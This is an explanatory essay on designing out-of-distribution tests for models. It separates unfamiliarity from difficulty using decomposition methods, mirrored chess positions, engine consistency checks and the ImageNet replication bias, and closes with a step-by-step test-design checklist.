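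One test of the method used census data and a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia, and it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the model's inputs and employment, 0.8 points to familiar kinds of people who were harder to predict, and 1.4 points to kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%, so the diagnosis was right.

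A large "unseen" part of a performance drop doesn't prove that any test cases were unseen. In another test, people aged 25 or under were overrepresented in the training data, but all ages were present. The part attributed to rare or unseen cases was still the largest, at 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 for familiar but harder cases. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

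### Checks and random boards together

In chess, the legal moves depend only on the position, so the relation between a board and its legal moves can't change. But if boards are grouped as coarsely as "check" and "no check", two boards in the same group can still differ in material, open lines and familiarity. The part of the performance drop attributed to a changed relation then includes the effects of all these differences.

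The illegal moves of GPT-5 with moderate reasoning show how little a single split can settle. Checks make up 3.4% of the positions after random moves and 54% of the random boards, which gives them 9.3% of the shared distribution. With the error rates from the random boards, the average there is

0.093 × 21.9% + 0.907 × 0.9% = 2.9%

GPT-5 made no illegal moves after random moves, so harder positions of familiar kinds contribute nothing to the 12.2 points. The changed relation accounts for 2.9 points, and the extra checks account for the other 9.3.

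Reversing the order gives the opposite answer. If the model makes no illegal moves in familiar positions, with or without check, then more checks in familiar positions would produce no errors, and the whole 12.2 points come from the changed relation. The errors arise mostly when a check occurs on a random board, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide a joint effect between its two causes.

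The sample is also small. All 17 answers on familiar checks were legal, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. At that rate, the surplus of checks alone would explain about eight of the 12.2 points, so it could account for anywhere from none to two thirds of them.

### Sets that hardly overlap

Cai and colleagues assume the probability that an input came from the test set stays away from 0 and 1. If the training and test sets share no kinds of input, there is no shared distribution and the split of the performance drop is invalid. If they share very few, a handful of inputs get nearly all the weight in the estimate.

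The random boards and the well-known positions fail this condition on material alone. Under the generator's limits, the strongest possible army has a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and three pawns, worth 34 points if a pawn is worth 1. White's material in the well-known positions averages about 39 points, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A single position at 34 would have raised that deviation to at least 0.22, so White has more than 34 points in all of them. A classifier could therefore separate the two sets perfectly using only White's material.

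Leaving material out of the description makes the calculation possible again, but the effect of material is then counted in the changed-relation part. Cai and colleagues had the same problem with satellite pictures. They compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to make its descriptions of old and new pictures hard to tell apart. Both lost about seven points on the new pictures. The changed relation accounted for none of the ordinary classifier's loss but 5.3 points of the other's, so making the descriptions overlap had moved loss into that part without reducing the total.

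Better statistics can't replace missing inputs. To compare familiar and unfamiliar boards of equal difficulty, someone has to make such boards.

### A familiar position in the mirror

Pleiss and colleagues argue that separating unfamiliarity from difficulty is "not possible" in chess, because unusual structure is partly why a position doesn't appear in human games. But they suggest that future work test rare but reachable positions with matched material and numbers of legal moves.

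Swapping left and right in a common position gives an even closer match, provided neither side can castle any more. Castling is the only rule that treats the two wings differently, so each legal move in the original corresponds to exactly one in the mirror image. Material, checks and the value of the position also stay the same, as in the recall experiments with people.

After eight standard moves by each side in the Ruy López, a very common opening, the FEN line is

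`r1bq1rk1/2p1bppp/p1np1n2/1p2p3/4P3/1BP2N2/PP1P1PPP/RNBQR1K1 w - - 1 9`

and its mirror image is

`1kr1qb1r/pppb1p2/2n1pn1p/3p2p1/3P4/2N2PB1/PPP1P1PP/1K1RQBNR w - - 1 9`

When a chess position is mirrored left to right, White's usual pawn move from h2 to h3 becomes a2 to a3. A database search can confirm that the mirrored position is rare. Remembering the original opening gives a model little direct help there, but a player who works from the rules faces the same task as before.

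Pleiss and colleagues are right if "structure" includes the exact squares, since a white king on b1 behind this pawn formation is unusual. But their test only requires the boards to be equally hard for a player who knows the rules and doesn't rely on memory, and mirrored boards meet that requirement.

This control doesn't work for most of the 500 well-known positions, because they come early in the game, when the players can still castle. For these positions, a researcher can instead swap the colours, flip the board top to bottom and give the move to the other side. This preserves everything, including castling rights, but it probably changes familiarity less than the first control does, because some openings also occur with the colours reversed.

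Pairing each position with its mirror image makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a model sees 500 such pairs. In 40 pairs it makes an illegal move only in the mirror image, and in 10 only in the original. If mirroring made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The 450 pairs with the same result don't affect this calculation, so positions that are hard or easy in both versions don't influence the comparison.

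### What mirror tests of engines measured

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such symmetries in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to find mistakes in chess engines that are too strong for people to correct. If an engine gives two equivalent boards different values, at least one value must be wrong. They swapped the colours in positions from the middle of master games. They also rotated and flipped random boards with four pieces per side and no pawns, where any orientation is equivalent, and recorded the largest difference in value.

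The values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of positions whose value changed by more than each amount.

| | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Stockfish with neural network, colours swapped | 25.0% | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Stockfish with hand-written rules, colours swapped | 16.4% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
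| Leela, pawnless boards | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Stockfish with neural network, pawnless boards | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Stockfish with hand-written rules, pawnless boards | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The two engines aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a win or loss as certain much sooner than Leela does. Leela's near-perfect score on swapped colours may also reflect its design more than its understanding. Networks of its type usually receive the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for both versions.

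These differences don't measure the effect of unfamiliarity. Fluri and colleagues flipped boards from left to right only when the originals were random too, so neither version was familiar. For Stockfish with the neural network, the value changed by more than 0.05 about as often after its own recommended move (25.6%) as after a colour swap. Limited search is a likely cause of both. Leela's values after recommended moves slowly became more consistent as it searched more deeply.

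Stockfish can value a position and its mirror image differently, so evaluating them separately adds noise to the comparison. It's better to translate the model's answer for the mirror image back to the original board and grade both answers there.

Mirroring the board has further limits as a test for language models. Reversing each row changes how the FEN line splits into tokens, so a model may misread it. Asking the model to name the piece on every square of both boards would show how often that happens. Mirroring also preserves many small patterns, and people still recall about four fifths as much from mirrored boards as from the originals, so a small drop in performance would not rule out memory. A reasoning model might also detect the symmetry and flip the board back before using what it has memorized, which is itself a way of dealing with an unfamiliar input.

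### Matching on a noisy measure

Most tasks have no exact symmetry, so researchers often select new inputs to match the old ones on some measured feature. A repeat of the ImageNet test shows how this can go wrong. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the same website used for the original test, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, and the best classifier on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

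Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. It also seemed unlikely that researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old test, since later classifiers had had more opportunity for such tuning yet lost less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

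Recht and colleagues tried to choose new test pictures that were as difficult as those in ImageNet. Paid workers looked at grids of pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select a picture, called its selection frequency, predicts well whether classifiers get it right, so the researchers chose new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those in ImageNet.

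Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw. About ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured frequency was only an estimate. Suppose that workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time. ImageNet, which had already been through a filter, has 80% clear pictures, and the unfiltered pool of candidates has 20%. Now take only pictures that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear picture gets that result with probability 0.194 and an unclear one with probability 0.121:

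ImageNet: 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 87% clear

Candidates: 0.2 × 0.194 / (0.2 × 0.194 + 0.8 × 0.121) = 29% clear

The measured scores match perfectly, but most of the selected candidates are unclear pictures that got lucky.

Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgements per picture and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set. The first measurements had been 71% and 73%. Changes to how they recruited workers may explain why both averages rose, but the reversal in order would be expected under the lucky-picture explanation. The original data also support that explanation, because the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten.

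They then estimated how large the drop would be if the true selection frequencies matched. Reweighting by the new measurements reduced it from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even 40 judgements leave some noise, and a standard correction for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Modelling the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, about 70% of the original drop came from how the pictures were selected.

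The remaining 3.6 points are not a clean measure of failure on new pictures either. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the model used for the correction doesn't account for this. The workers' standards may also have shifted over the years, in which case ImageNet's pictures passed both the old and the new ones. After the correction, it is also no longer clear that later classifiers lose less. Each point gained on the old test had seemed to bring 1.13 points on the new one, but the corrected figure is 1.01, with a margin of 0.09.

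Chess researchers can avoid this problem by matching boards on material, checks and the number of legal moves, which a program can count exactly. The problem would arise if they matched boards on difficulty estimated from a few attempts by a player or a brief engine search.

### Why two chess studies disagree

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that language models fail to apply the rules of chess robustly in unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* concludes that a chess model does apply them in positions very different from its training data. The two studies differed in their models, training, boards and proportion of checks.

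| | GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Chess-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly unknown | 525 million positions, each with a move by Stockfish |
| Form of the position | Ordinary text | 77 tokens for every position |
| Form of the answer | A written move | One of 1,968 possible moves |
| Strangest boards | Two random armies | Knights and rooks against a lone king |
| Side to move in check | 54% | 0% |
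| Illegal moves, familiar positions | 0% | 0% |
| Illegal moves, strangest boards | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Illegal moves there without check | 0.9% | 9.8% |

The measured results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Both systems made no illegal moves on familiar boards, but about one in ten of their moves was illegal on the least familiar boards. That rate fits neither of the standards used to interpret it. Pleiss and colleagues compare it with a player who knows the rules and should never break them, while Mészáros and colleagues compare it with a system that only repeats patterns and should break them constantly.

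GPT-5 did better than the specialised model on boards without check. The boards with up to 15 knights are stranger in other ways, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 is better at following the rules. Still, the result means the two studies don't support the claim that specialised training teaches the rules and general training doesn't.

Reasoning explains much of the remaining contrast. The worst results from Pleiss and colleagues come from models that had to answer with little or no reasoning. The chess-only model doesn't reason in writing either, but it was trained only to choose moves, on about 2.6 billion examples (counting repeats), all with legal answers. Its fixed input format also removes most of the difficulty of reading a FEN line.

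One way to test these explanations is to run the trained model from Mészáros and colleagues on the 500 random boards and compare its errors with and without check. They have released the model, and both groups have released their code and data. If the model also failed mainly in check, the share of checks would explain much of the disagreement. If it made legal moves on almost all the boards, its training and input format would be more likely reasons.

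### Designing a test in order

The order matters, because a problem in the inputs is cheap to fix before anyone runs a model and sometimes impossible to fix afterwards.

1. Decide what result would count against the memory explanation, and choose an outcome that depends on little else, such as legal moves instead of centipawn loss.
2. List the features that could make an input harder for someone who has never seen either set. For chess, these include checks, double checks, pins, legal moves, material and hanging pieces. Count them in a trial batch from the generator and in the familiar set.
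3. Remove the differences that are easy to remove. Reject surplus boards with check, for example, or take familiar positions from later in the game. Then count everything again, since each new filter shifts other features.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell the sets apart from the listed features, without information about familiarity. If it nearly always succeeds, no later adjustment will work, and the test needs new inputs between the two extremes.
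5. Add pairs that differ in familiarity and as little else as possible, such as positions and their mirror images. Where no symmetry exists, match on features that a program can count exactly. If the only available measure is noisy, use one set of measurements to select the inputs and a fresh set to check the match.
6. Add familiar inputs that are hard, such as famous puzzles and well-known positions with check. Include enough of each kind: to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in illegal moves from 2% to 6%, a researcher needs nearly 400 positions in each group.
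7. Confirm that every generated input has a right answer. People should judge pictures, including those that the system got right, and a rules program can check chess boards.
8. Test whether the system can read the input, for example by having it copy out the board. Set a generous token limit and decide in advance how to count unfinished answers.
9. Run reference agents on the same inputs: a random mover, an engine and, if possible, people.
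10. Publish the error rates for each kind of input along with the overall average, and split the drop in both orders. If the two splits disagree, report the range.
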